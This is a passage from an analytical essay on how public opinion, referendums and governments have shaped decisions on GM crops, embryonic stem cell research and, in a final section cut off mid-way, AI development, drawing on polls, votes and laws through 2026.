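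A parliamentary committee had a better argument against the maize. It said the atrazine made the trial comparison invalid and wanted new tests before any planting (BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004)). A reanalysis in Nature that month found that a ban on such chemicals would probably reduce but not eliminate the advantage of GM maize for weeds. This finding supported Beckett, although it rested on the few fields where farmers had used other herbicides.

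Public preferences did affect the terms of the decision. Beckett promised a legally backed code of practice to keep GM and other crops apart, guidance for areas that wanted to go GM-free voluntarily, and consultation on a compensation scheme for non-GM farmers that the GM industry would have to fund. On 31 March the maize's developer, Bayer CropScience, abandoned plans to grow it in the UK. The company said that the conditions were still undefined and the delay would make its five-year-old variety "economically unviable" (Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004)). The government's study had found only small benefits for British farmers, and supermarkets had told the government there was no market for GM food. No commercial GM crop was planted, which was the outcome most respondents had asked for, although the government had decided otherwise.

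### Europe's halt on approvals and the WTO ruling

Britain could not have licensed the maize on its own, because the EU approves GM crops for all its members. The developer submits evidence, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks to health and the environment, and national governments vote. Governments have often voted on grounds other than the safety evidence.

The EU approved no new GM product between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until there were rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The EU never passed a law imposing the halt, and its scientific committees had given favourable opinions on many of the products awaiting approval.

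The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In September 2006 its panel found that the halt had caused "undue delay" in general and for 24 of the 27 products in dispute, in breach of the relevant treaty. It also ruled against bans that six EU countries had placed on products the EU had already approved, because no adequate risk assessment supported them. The panel did not decide whether GM products were safe.

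The treaty lets a country choose how much risk it will accept, but requires scientific evidence that the risk exists. A government with a cautious electorate may therefore set a strict standard for a demonstrated hazard, but it cannot use the electorate's caution as proof of the hazard. The ruling changed little in practice. Approvals had already resumed, and Canada and Argentina later settled.

A 2015 EU directive lets a country refuse to grow an approved GM crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use, farm policy, social and economic effects or public order, as long as they do not contradict the safety assessment. By October that year, 17 countries and four regions, including Scotland and Wales, had asked to be left out of existing or pending permits. These refusals are openly based on preference, which makes them more honest than the national bans the WTO panel rejected, where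 governments had presented a political choice as a finding about safety.

The directive covers only cultivation. Countries that refuse to grow GM crops still import large quantities of GM soya for animal feed. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a similar opt-out for imported food and feed, but the European Parliament rejected it, partly because it would have divided the single market. Farmers in the EU grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, and almost all of it is grown in Spain.

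### Switzerland's five-year ban

Swiss voters decided on GM restrictions directly. In 1998 two-thirds rejected an initiative that would have banned GM animals and any release of GM organisms into the environment. In November 2005, against the federal government's advice, 55.7% of voters and a majority in every canton approved a narrower measure, a five-year moratorium on commercial GM cultivation that did not affect imports.

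During the moratorium, Switzerland ran a national research programme of some 30 projects, which reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment from GM plants. Parliament still extended the moratorium, as it has each time it was about to expire, most recently to the end of 2030. Voters approved a five-year moratorium, which will by then have lasted 25 years. Austria's parliament similarly turned a narrow vote against one nuclear plant into a permanent ban. Defenders of the extensions can point out that 50,000 signatures would have forced a referendum on any of them, and nobody collected enough. The moratorium also helps Swiss farmers, who sell their produce as GM-free. The Swiss can decide whether that justifies the ban, but their own research does not support it on safety grounds.

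### The 2026 law on new genomic techniques

Newer methods such as CRISPR let breeders make small changes at a chosen point in a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM rules covered plants produced this way. Breeders objected that the rules did not apply to older varieties made by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which causes many random changes.

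The EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026, according to *Update on gene editing in agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026). The regulation creates two categories of plants. NGT-1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify that a plant qualifies, the law treats it like a conventional one. NGT-2 covers plants with more complex changes and keeps the existing requirements for risk assessment and authorisation. The new rules apply from 2028, two years after the regulation enters into force.

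The basic division rests on the scientific argument that identical plants carry identical risks however breeders made them, but some of the exceptions do not rest on that argument. At the Parliament's request, plants that tolerate herbicides or produce their own insecticide can never count as NGT-1, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). The British trials give some support for caution about herbicide tolerance. But the harm they found came from the spraying, so they would justify the same caution towards conventional herbicide-tolerant crops, which the regulation does not cover. Organic farmers may not use NGT-1 plants, a rule that protects their customers' expectations about what they are buying.

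A coalition of 30 farming and food organisations welcomed the law, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) carried the opposite view, that the Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. One complaint is that, under the compromise the Parliament and governments reached in December 2025, NGT-1 seeds carry a label but food made from the plants does not. Shoppers who object to gene editing will have to buy organic food, which the FDA also recommended to people who wanted to avoid cloned animals.

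England, outside the EU, relaxed its rules earlier. In a 2021 consultation, nearly nine in ten of the individuals who replied wanted gene-edited organisms to remain under the GM rules. The government still went ahead with a 2023 law exempting those that traditional breeding could have produced, and the exemption took effect for plants in November 2025. After GM Nation?, officials had good reason not to treat the replies as a poll, but they did not commission a representative survey and act on it instead.

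### Labels as an alternative to a ban

The United States has never held a national vote on growing GM crops. Since 1986 federal agencies have regulated them under laws written for food, pesticides and plant pests. GM varieties now cover more than 90% of the country's maize, soya and cotton land. A few counties have held votes, starting with Mendocino in California, which banned GM cultivation in March 2004.

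The larger American fight has been over labels. California's Proposition 37 in 2012 would have required them on many GM foods. Polls that September showed about 60% in favour, but it lost with 48.6% of the vote. Opponents, mostly seed and food companies, spent about $46 million against supporters' roughly $9 million, and warned of higher grocery bills and badly drafted exemptions. The fall in support resembles what Sapolsky described in fluoridation campaigns, where voters who heard conflicting claims chose whatever changed least, and in California this effect helped the industry.

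Vermont then passed its own labelling law, which took effect in July 2016. Within weeks Congress replaced it with a national rule, mandatory since 2022, that requires companies to disclose "bioengineered" food. The rule let them use words, a symbol, a code to scan or a number to text. The agriculture department exempted highly refined products such as sugar and oil if tests could detect no modified DNA in them. In October 2025 a federal appeals court held that the department was wrong to exempt them on that basis.

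Labelling GM food has a clear advantage over banning it, because shoppers can make different choices without having to persuade each other. Fluoridated water doesn't allow this, since every household gets the same supply. With labels, people who distrust the regulators can avoid GM food, and people who want cheaper food can buy it. This worked in Britain for a time. From 1996 two supermarket chains sold clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes at a lower price than the ordinary kind, and it sold well until opinion turned and the shops withdrew it.

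Opponents of mandatory labels reply that a government warning would imply a danger that the evidence does not support. In 2018, Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found some evidence against this when they compared opinion in Vermont with opinion elsewhere in the United States. Opposition to GM food fell by 19% in Vermont after labels appeared. Perhaps people worry less about something they can avoid. But the labels were on shelves only briefly, and the result comes from one small state.

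Europe requires labels on food when more than 0.9% of an ingredient is GM, but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals fed on GM crops, even though most GM material in Europe goes into animal feed. Shops may respond to labels by removing the labelled products, so shoppers who would have bought them no longer can. Labels also do not address the concerns of people who object to the planting itself, including the many opponents who, psychologists have found, would want GM crops prohibited whatever their benefits.

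Keeping GM and non-GM crops apart also has physical limits. In GM Nation?, 18% of respondents would accept GM crops only if there were no risk of cross-contamination. Squire's institute found some cross-pollination in oilseed rape even at several kilometres, and stray rape plants can persist for ten years. Squire thinks a threshold of about 1% between neighbouring fields is achievable, but a farmer who wanted to switch a field back from GM rape could not be sure of meeting it within about five years. Demanding zero contamination therefore amounts to banning GM rape, but the demand would be much easier to meet for maize, which has no wild relatives in Britain and leaves no stray plants after the winter.

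### Farmers and consumers without a vote

Europe's choices may also affect people in Africa and Asia who had no part in them. If everyone affected by a decision should have a say, these people should too, but whether European preferences have harmed them is disputed.

In the 2008 book *Starved for Science*, the political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued that European aid agencies and campaigners encouraged African governments to copy Europe's strict rules on GM crops, and that fear of losing European customers added to the pressure. The most cited example is Zambia, which in 2002 refused American GM maize, even when milled, while close to three million people needed food aid. Officials mentioned health and exports, although Zambia sold very little maize to Europe. However, Zambia sent its own scientists abroad to investigate before it confirmed the refusal, and the World Food Programme found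 other grain, so the mass starvation that many feared did not happen.

The fear of losing exports had some basis. In 2009 European inspectors found traces of an unapproved GM variety in Canadian flax, and Canada abruptly lost a market that had taken most of its flax exports. A poorer country with one or two export crops might sensibly avoid that risk even if its scientists thought the technology safe.

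How much farmers have lost from restrictions on GM crops depends on how much the crops would have helped them. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that, on average, GM crops had raised adopters' yields by 22% and profits by 68%, and cut their pesticide use by 37%. The gains in yield and profit were larger in developing countries. Most of these farmers grew insect-resistant cotton and maize or herbicide-tolerant soya. In a 2020 study of two decades of Indian cotton, K. R. Kranthi and Glenn Davis Stone attributed most of the increase in yields to fertiliser and other changes. They also found that farmers were spending more on insecticide than before GM cotton arrived, because other pests had replaced the ones it killed. The gains from GM crops seem real, but they may not last without good pest management.

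The most bitter dispute is over Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A to children who lack it. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over a decade. They inferred this by comparing the expected benefits with the years of waiting, which assumes that the rice was ready to plant. Stone and Dominic Glover replied that it was not ready, because early versions yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew. The Philippines approved Golden Rice in 2021, but an appeals court revoked the permit in 2024 after a petition by Filipino farmers' groups and the international campaign group Greenpeace.

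India and Bangladesh offer the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because they made different decisions about the same GM aubergine technology. In 2009 India's regulator cleared a variety engineered to resist a caterpillar that ruins much of the crop. The environment minister held seven public hearings, found strong opposition and in February 2010 imposed a moratorium that is still in place. Bangladesh approved the technology in 2013. In a randomised trial there, farmers who received the GM seed harvested about 50% more than those given a conventional variety, and cut their pesticide use by more than a third. Indian growers have gone without that gain for over a decade because of their own government's decision.

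## Embryonic stem cells: moral objection, public funding and the ballot

European governments that kept out GM crops usually cited safety, even when voters had other reasons. Opponents of embryonic stem cell research objected openly on moral grounds. They believed the research destroyed human lives, and proof that it was safe and useful would not have changed their minds.

Stem cells are unspecialised cells that can turn into other kinds. Embryonic stem cells can become almost any of the more than 200 types in the body, while those in adult tissue usually produce only a few. Researchers take embryonic stem cells from embryos about five days old, which are hollow balls of one or two hundred cells. They remove the inner cluster of cells, which would have formed the body, and grow it in a dish. This ends the embryo's development. The cells can keep dividing for years as a "line" that many laboratories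 share.

A University of Wisconsin team first isolated stem cells from human embryos in 1998, using some left over from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors usually create more embryos than they implant. Scientists hoped to use such cells to replace those that diabetes, Parkinson's disease or a spinal injury destroys. The Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* cites a survey that counted nearly 400,000 frozen embryos in American clinics. Patients had set aside about 11,000 of them for research, enough for perhaps 275 stem cell lines.

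### What biologists could not settle

In his *Address to the Nation on Stem Cell Research* (2001), President George W. Bush said he kept asking whether the frozen embryos were human life that deserved protection, and whether scientists should use them to save others if clinics were going to discard them anyway. On the first question, one researcher told him that a five-day embryo was only a "pre-embryo" because it could not develop on its own. An ethicist replied that everyone started life as such a cluster of cells. On the second, some people thought it wasteful to refuse a couple's donation, and others answered that it is wrong to experiment on a living being just because it is about to die.

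Some arguments about the moral status of embryos rest on biology. Until about 14 days after fertilisation an embryo can still split into twins, and some philosophers infer that it is not yet an individual who could be wronged. Their opponents reply that a flatworm is one animal even though it can be cut into two living worms. Embryologists can say when twinning stops being possible, but they have no special authority on whether it matters morally.

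Three American expert panels agreed on how the embryo develops but disagreed about what it is owed. In 1979 a federal ethics board called research on embryos up to 14 days old "ethically defensible but still legitimately controverted", and declined to advise on whether the government should fund it. A 1994 panel held that an early embryo deserved serious moral consideration, though less than an infant. It would have let the government fund the creation of embryos for research in some cases, but President Clinton overruled it on that point. The council of scientists, doctors, lawyers and theologians that Bush set up in 2001 published a report of more than 400 pages that took no ethical position, as Russo noted in *No decision on stem cells*.

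Scientists did have authority on whether other cells could do the same job, which affects how much patients lose under a moral rule against using embryos. Elias Zerhouni, whom Bush had appointed to run the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, told senators in 2007 that claims of equal potential for adult stem cells did not "hold scientific water". Someone who thinks an embryo has the rights of a child could accept Zerhouni's evidence and still oppose the research.

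### The 2001 funding limit and two vetoes

Since 1996 Congress has attached the Dickey Amendment to the annual health budget. It forbids federal spending on research "in which" embryos are destroyed, but does not restrict privately funded research. In 1999 government lawyers argued that this wording allowed federal money to pay for research on embryonic stem cells if private money had paid for extracting them. The Clinton administration wrote rules on this basis but left office before it made any grants.

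On 9 August 2001 Bush announced a narrower policy. Federal money could support research on lines that already existed, but not on lines made later. The President's Council on Bioethics' *Monitoring Stem Cell Research* (2004) explains the reasoning through a problem in moral philosophy, how to benefit from a past wrong without sharing the guilt. Traditionally, the person who benefits must have taken no part in the act, must do nothing to encourage its repetition and must reaffirm the principle it broke. The cut-off date met the second condition, because nobody who destroyed an embryo after that evening could expect federal funding as a result.

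Scientists complained of too few lines. The NIH listed 78 as eligible, but only 21 were available by early 2009. The President's Council on Bioethics observed that this complaint missed the point of the policy, since Bush had not set out to fund as much research as the law allowed. Critics had to argue with the policy's moral premise, and many in Congress rejected it.

In May 2005 the House of Representatives voted 238 to 194 to pass a bill lifting the date limit. The Senate passed it in July 2006 by 63 to 37, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Bush Vetoes Bill to Loosen Policy on Stem-Cell Research*. Bush vetoed it the next day, the first veto of his presidency. The House then voted 235 to 193 to override him, 51 votes short of the two-thirds it needed, as The Alabama Baptist's *Bush vetoes embryonic stem-cell bill; House fails to override veto* reports. Congress passed a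 similar bill in 2007, and Bush vetoed that too.

Bush's *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval* (2006) objected that the bill would compel taxpayers to fund the deliberate destruction of embryos. This overstated the case, because the Dickey Amendment would still have stopped the government from paying for the destruction, and the bill covered only research on the resulting cells. The objection works if funding the research rewards the destruction, which is a reasonable view, but Bush didn't argue for it. In the *Message to the Senate of the United States* (2007), he added that scientists were finding ways to reprogram adult cells to behave like embryonic ones. Five months later, teams in Japan and Wisconsin announced that they had done this with human skin cells, producing induced pluripotent stem cells.

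The vetoes set one elected branch against another. Bush had announced his policy three years before voters re-elected him, so he could claim a mandate, and the Constitution lets a president block a bill with the support of more than a third of one chamber. Most scientists in the field supported the vetoed bills, as did most of the public, according to most polls.

### How wording moved the polls

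During the 2006 override debate, the Democratic congressman Steny Hoyer spoke of "more than 70 percent of the American people" (Hoyer (2006), in *Stem Cell Research Enhancement Act of 2005*). The Catholic bishops cited a poll in which six in ten opposed funding. Both sides had real polls to cite. Matthew Nisbet, a communication researcher who studied more than 150 such polls, compared two from 2001, according to Ohio State University's *As Stem-Cell Debate Heats Up, Public Still Uninformed And Undecided* (2004). One, from a diabetes charity, asked about extra embryos "donated to research" and mentioned eight diseases or injuries that the cells might cure, and 65% were in favour. The other, from the bishops' conference, asked about "experiments" on "live" embryos at taxpayers' expense, and 70% were against.

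*Public Opinion and the Embryo Debates* (Levin 2008) reports a February 2008 survey in which the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative institute, tried several question wordings on the same 1,003 adults.

| What the interviewer asked about | Favourable to the research | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research in general | 69% | 19% |
| Embryonic stem cell research, after an explanation that it destroys embryos | 52% | 42% |
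| Research on unwanted IVF embryos | 47% | 48% |
| Whether destroying embryos is ethical because it could help cure disease | 41% | 51% |
| Whether the costs of disease exceed the costs of destroying embryos | 54% | 39% |
| Whether an embryo is a developing human life that nobody should destroy for research | 33% | 62% |

At least 16% must have agreed with both of the last two statements. Levin, who had worked on domestic policy in Bush's White House, concludes that the public had no settled view and responded to whichever aspect of the issue it was shown. There is evidence for this, as only 17% called themselves very familiar with the research. Almost 40% of those who claimed some knowledge wrongly believed that embryonic cells had already produced treatments, against 23% of those who claimed none. People also tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads out, which would raise the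 figures for both.

But the two answers do not contradict each other. A person can think that a disease does more harm than the loss of some embryos and still think it wrong to destroy them, just as most people would not kill one patient to supply organs for five. Some of the apparent confusion may have been a conflict between two things the respondents cared about. The objectors also felt more strongly, with 34% of the sample firmly calling the destruction unethical and 25% firmly defending it.

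Gallup's *Stem Cell Research* gives a steadier measure because the company has asked the same question every year. The share of Americans who called medical research using stem cells from human embryos morally acceptable rose from 52% in 2002 to 61% in 2006 and 64% in 2007, while about 30% called it wrong in each of the two veto years. The question, which Gallup read out in a list of moral issues, includes the word "medical" and doesn't mention the embryo's destruction. That wording probably increases approval, but it cannot explain the rise because it did not change.

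A modest majority seems to have supported research on leftover embryos at the time of the vetoes, though with much less certainty than the 70% figure suggested. Support did not extend to cloning. Pew Research Center's *Introduction and Summary* found 77% against scientific experiments in human cloning and 17% in favour, while people who had followed the stem cell debate favoured government funding by 50% to 35%. Bush said in 2001, "I strongly oppose human cloning, as do most Americans." He was right about majority opinion on cloning, but he did not treat majority opinion as a reason to change his mind on funding.

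### Five state votes

Several states chose to fund the research themselves, and others debated whether to permit it. Voters decided the question directly five times.

| Vote | Proposal | State borrowing | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2004 (Proposition 71) | Create a stem cell institute and a constitutional right to do the research | $3 billion | 59% | 41% |
| Missouri, 2006 (Amendment 2) | Protect any stem cell research that federal law allows | None | 51% | 49% |
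| New Jersey, 2007 | Pay for research grants | $450 million | 47% | 53% |
| Michigan, 2008 (Proposal 2) | Let researchers use embryos left over from fertility treatment | None | 53% | 47% |
| California, 2020 (Proposition 14) | Give the California institute more money | $5.5 billion | 51% | 49% |

California's first measure was a direct response to Bush's policy. It gave priority to research that the federal government would not fund, and provided about $300 million a year for ten years. Federal spending on research with embryonic lines was a little over $130 million in total in the six years to 2007. The bonds that funded the California measure would cost the state's residents about $6 billion with interest.

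A ballot on borrowing combines the moral question with one about debt. New Jersey's voters may have objected to either, since the state was short of money. But they did not oppose all new debt, since on the same day they approved $200 million of borrowing to preserve open land. The Missouri and Michigan measures included no funding, so their results are a cleaner test of moral opinion. Support in both states was close to the 52% who backed embryonic research in the 2008 survey after an interviewer explained it.

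Michigan's vote also changed the most for scientists, because it lifted a state ban that had made destroying an embryo for research a felony. In Missouri, some legislators had been trying to ban the cloning of embryos for stem cells, and the amendment took away their power to do so. Many voters may have misread its wording. According to the ballot summary, the amendment would ban human cloning, but the text defined that as implanting a cloned embryo in a uterus, so researchers could still clone embryos to extract stem cells. Nearly all of the campaign's roughly $30 million came from James and Virginia Stowers, who had founded a medical research institute in Kansas City that the amendment protected.

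By 2020 the federal limit that California had set out to avoid no longer existed. Supporters of Proposition 14 argued that the institute was running out of money with treatments still in trials. The proposition's critics had a good point about governance, since a 2012 Institute of Medicine review had found that too many of the institute's board members came from organisations that received its grants. Voters approved the money, but by a much smaller margin than in 2004.

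### From Obama's order to the 2026 pause

President Obama lifted Bush's funding limit in March 2009. Christianity Today's *Members of President's Bioethics Council Voice Objections* (2009) quotes a statement in which ten members of the council objected that Bush had never banned the research and had tried to reconcile it with people's moral concerns. The Dickey Amendment still prevented federal money from paying for the creation of new stem cell lines. In 2010 a federal judge ruled that the amendment also covered research on the cells. An appeals court reversed him the next year, accepting the reading of "in which" that government lawyers had proposed in 1999.

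On 23 January 2026 the NIH stopped reviewing new stem cell lines while it considered whether research still needed embryonic cells. Scientists may still use the 503 lines it had already approved. NIH (2026) gave practical reasons for the pause. The agency had approved no new line since December 2023, and its spending on reprogrammed adult cells was rising while its spending on embryonic cells had levelled off. It took public comments until 24 April and has announced no decision since.

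The International Society for Stem Cell Research replied that reprogrammed cells cannot fully replace embryonic ones and that new lines may fill gaps in the existing collection. It pointed to late-stage trials of treatments made from embryonic cells, according to *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*. The promise of the 2004 campaigns has since become more concrete. In a trial published in 2025, 10 of 12 patients with severe type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin injections a year after receiving a full dose of insulin-producing cells grown from an embryonic line.

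The society also argued that new restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", because federal money already cannot pay for that. This claim is too strong if, as Bush's policy assumed, the prospect of federally funded users gives private laboratories a reason to destroy embryos to make new lines. But so few new lines reach the NIH that the effect must be small. The NIH has framed its review as a scientific question, and the society's members deserve more deference on that question than on the status of the embryo. In May 2026, 59% of Americans still told Gallup that the research was morally acceptable, and 29% said it was wrong.

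### Britain's 14-day limit

Britain chose to limit embryo research by the embryo's age. In 1982, four years after the first IVF birth, the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on the technology. Its 16 members could not agree on what an embryo was. Three opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating them for research. In 1984 the majority recommended that the law allow research up to 14 days after fertilisation and make later research a crime.

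The 14-day limit has some biological basis. At about 15 days a groove called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form, and after that an embryo can no longer become twins. But the Warnock report conceded that development is continuous and that no single stage matters more than the rest. It recommended a precise limit to ease public anxiety and because days are easy to count. People who thought an embryo deserved no protection, or some protection, could accept the limit, but those who thought it deserved full protection could not.

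In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, which failed only for lack of time. Scientists and patients' groups campaigned for five years to keep the research legal, and in 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow it under licence, with the 14-day limit and a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to enforce it.

The compromise barely restricted scientists at first, since nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for 14 days. The limit began to matter in 2016, when two teams came close to it. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that advises on medical ethics, recommended raising it to 30 days. Researchers could then study the start of organ formation and the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Applicants who wanted to go past 14 days would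 have to justify a specific limit for their project, and the HFEA would enforce that limit.

The council held a public dialogue before deciding, and says its safeguards reflect participants' concern for a clear legal limit, research that benefits the public and strong oversight. An objector can fairly ask what a limit is worth if it moves as soon as scientists reach it. The best reply is that Warnock's limit was a political settlement from the start, and those who made it never claimed to have found the day on which an embryo acquires rights. Parliament can legitimately reopen such a settlement, and only Parliament can change the limit.

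### The 2007 consultation on human-animal embryos

In late 2006 researchers in London and Newcastle asked the HFEA for permission to make embryos by putting the nucleus of a human cell into a cow's egg with its own nucleus removed. They wanted to use cow eggs because human eggs were scarce. The embryos would be more than 99% human genetically, and the researchers planned to extract stem cells from them within the 14-day limit to study diseases. The government noted public unease and proposed a ban.

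Before ruling on the applications, the HFEA commissioned a poll of about 2,000 people, held discussion groups and invited written responses. In the poll, 35% agreed with creating embryos with a little animal material purely for research, and 48% disagreed. When pollsters said the work might help scientists understand conditions such as Parkinson's and motor neurone disease, 61% agreed and 25% disagreed. Most of the roughly 800 written responses were hostile, as the self-selected replies to GM Nation? had been four years earlier.

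Nisbet's criticism of the American polls could also apply to this 26-point swing, because the second question included a possible benefit but not its likelihood. But calling an embryo "live" or "donated" changes only how the same act is described, whereas the purpose of an experiment is a reason for doing it. Someone who dislikes mixing human and animal material for its own sake may accept it to study a fatal disease. The discussion groups moved in the same direction as members learned more. The HFEA concluded in September 2007 that it had no fundamental reason to forbid such embryos, and that the public would accept them only under tight regulation and for a medical purpose. In May 2008 the Commons rejected a ban by 336 votes to 176.

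### Switzerland and Germany

Swiss voters approved a stem cell law on 28 November 2004, after opponents had collected enough signatures to force a referendum. About 66% voted yes, with a turnout of 37%. The law lets scientists extract cells from leftover IVF embryos up to seven days old if the couple consents, and forbids creating embryos for research. A year later, voters banned GM crops for five years. Swiss voters evidently did not distrust biotechnology as such, and were more willing to allow research that might cure people than a crop few of them wanted.

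Germany has been much stricter, partly because of the memory of Nazi medical crimes. Its Embryo Protection Act of 1990 makes it a crime to use an embryo for anything but its own preservation. The act left open whether scientists could import cells from embryos destroyed abroad. In 2002 parliament banned such imports in principle, but allowed them for important research that could not be done otherwise, provided the cell lines were made before 1 January 2002. The cutoff date meant that German demand would give nobody abroad a reason to destroy another embryo.

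The old lines deteriorated, and researchers asked for newer ones. In April 2008 parliament voted 346 to 228 to move the cut-off date to 1 May 2007. Supporters called this a one-time adjustment. But a cut-off discourages future destruction of embryos only if people believe it will hold, and once a parliament has moved the date, a foreign laboratory can reasonably hope that it will do so again. Bush refused to move his own date, which was at least consistent with the purpose of having one.

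Officials were often more restrictive than the public in these disputes. Bush vetoed bills that most Americans probably supported, Michigan voters allowed research that their legislature had criminalised, and the British government proposed to ban experiments that most people accepted once they knew the purpose. This reverses the usual picture of a fearful public holding back a technology that experts favour. But Americans were firmly against cloning, and poll results on embryos depended heavily on wording. Italy is harder to classify. In a 2005 referendum, some 88% of those who voted wanted to loosen a strict law on embryo research, but the Catholic Church had urged people to stay at home, and turnout of about a quarter was too low for the vote to count.

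### Withholding money and forbidding research

Bush and the German parliament both set a cut-off date, for the same moral reason. A scientist who worked on a newer line with private money broke no law in the United States but risked up to three years in prison in Germany.

The President's Council on Bioethics set out why the distinction between funding research and permitting it matters. A government that funds an activity declares it good in the name of the whole country, whereas refusing to fund it makes no such declaration and leaves people free to go ahead. American opponents of embryo research had mostly given up seeking a federal ban, though many of them considered the research a form of homicide. Defenders of the Dickey Amendment argued that supporters of the research should in return do without federal money. The council also gave the reply that everyone in a democracy pays for some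 things they abhor, including wars, so a strong moral objection cannot by itself decide what the government buys.

That reply is persuasive against the claim that taxpayers have a right not to fund what they oppose, but scientists are not entitled to the money. A government turns down most grant applications without having to prove that the research is wrong. A ban needs a stronger justification because it also stops people who would pay for the work themselves. It is harder to say whether a majority's moral disapproval could ever be enough for a ban.

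How much refusing public funding differs from banning research depends on who else will pay. The NIH and other federal agencies spent over $20 billion on medical research in 2003, and laboratories that took federal grants had to keep equipment bought with them apart from any work on newer stem cell lines. Harvard could raise private money and California could borrow, but a university in a poorer state could do neither. In Britain, research on human-animal embryos stopped without a ban. Parliament had made it legal, but by early 2009 the public funding bodies had turned down the applications to pay for it. One of the scientists wondered whether reviewers' moral views had played a part. The funders said they had judged the proposals on scientific merit.

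## Artificial intelligence: national polls and local votes on data centres

Parliaments and presidents decided most disputes over embryo research, but the US Congress has passed no general law on how companies develop AI. The main evidence of what Americans want therefore comes from polls and, in 2026, local votes on data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI.

### What the polls found

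In the September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults called AI development too fast. According to Labow, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans took that view. CBS News commissioned its own poll that month, and its *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University in Connecticut and Fox News also ran polls, described in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025).

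Other sponsors have more of a stake in the answers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, backed a 2025 Gallup survey. Bryson Gillette, which sells communications advice, ran the survey that Mousicos reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

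| Poll | Date | Respondents | Choice or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Four options for what US AI companies should do | 47% slow down, 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety |
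| Bryson Gillette (Mousicos) | Late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% opposed |
| Fox News (Balara) | Published 18 December 2025 | Registered voters | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | Adults | An immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
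| Gallup | 2025 | Adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible | 80% keep rules, 9% fast |

Every poll found a majority for caution, including the one whose backers worry most about China. The polls differ on whether people want a halt. Nearly two-thirds supported a pause when the Future of Life Institute asked about it, but only 30% chose to stop when Quinnipiac also offered slowing down. In the institute's survey, nearly three-quarters also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third must have backed both that and a pause. Many people seem to endorse whichever cautious policy an interviewer describes. Quinnipiac's 30% is probably the better estimate of how many Americans would choose a halt over slower progress, and it agrees with CBS's finding.

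Most of these questions left out the drawbacks of delay, such as a medicine arriving five years later. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, wrote a questionnaire that comes closer to measuring informed preferences. Before answering, respondents read that some experts fear AI could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, and then read what other experts think of those fears. Unlike members of a citizen panel, they do not discuss the subject with anyone.

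People who want slower AI development have different fears. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A ban on superintelligence would not protect Theusch's job, since self-driving trucks do not require it.

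Many Americans distrust both AI companies and politicians on AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither political party to handle AI well, and 31% approved of President Trump's handling of it. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how the most advanced AI develops, international scientific bodies, government regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked above technology companies. Americans apparently want specialists to have a large say, as long as they do not work for the developers.

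### Researchers and the public on the same questions

Few surveys put the same questions to AI specialists and the public. In the 2025 Pew comparison, the two groups differed sharply about AI's prospects but wanted similar amounts of regulation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found almost the reverse on a narrower subject, whether AI systems could come to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Its May 2024 survey covered 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and a representative sample of 825 American adults.

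Researchers and the public made similar forecasts. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that such a system already existed and a 70% chance that one would exist by 2100. The public's medians were 5% and 60%. But 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 17% of researchers. Two-thirds of the public wanted immediate regulation, while researchers split 41% to 40%. Most researchers (66%) opposed a government ban, while 41% of the public opposed one and 31% supported it.

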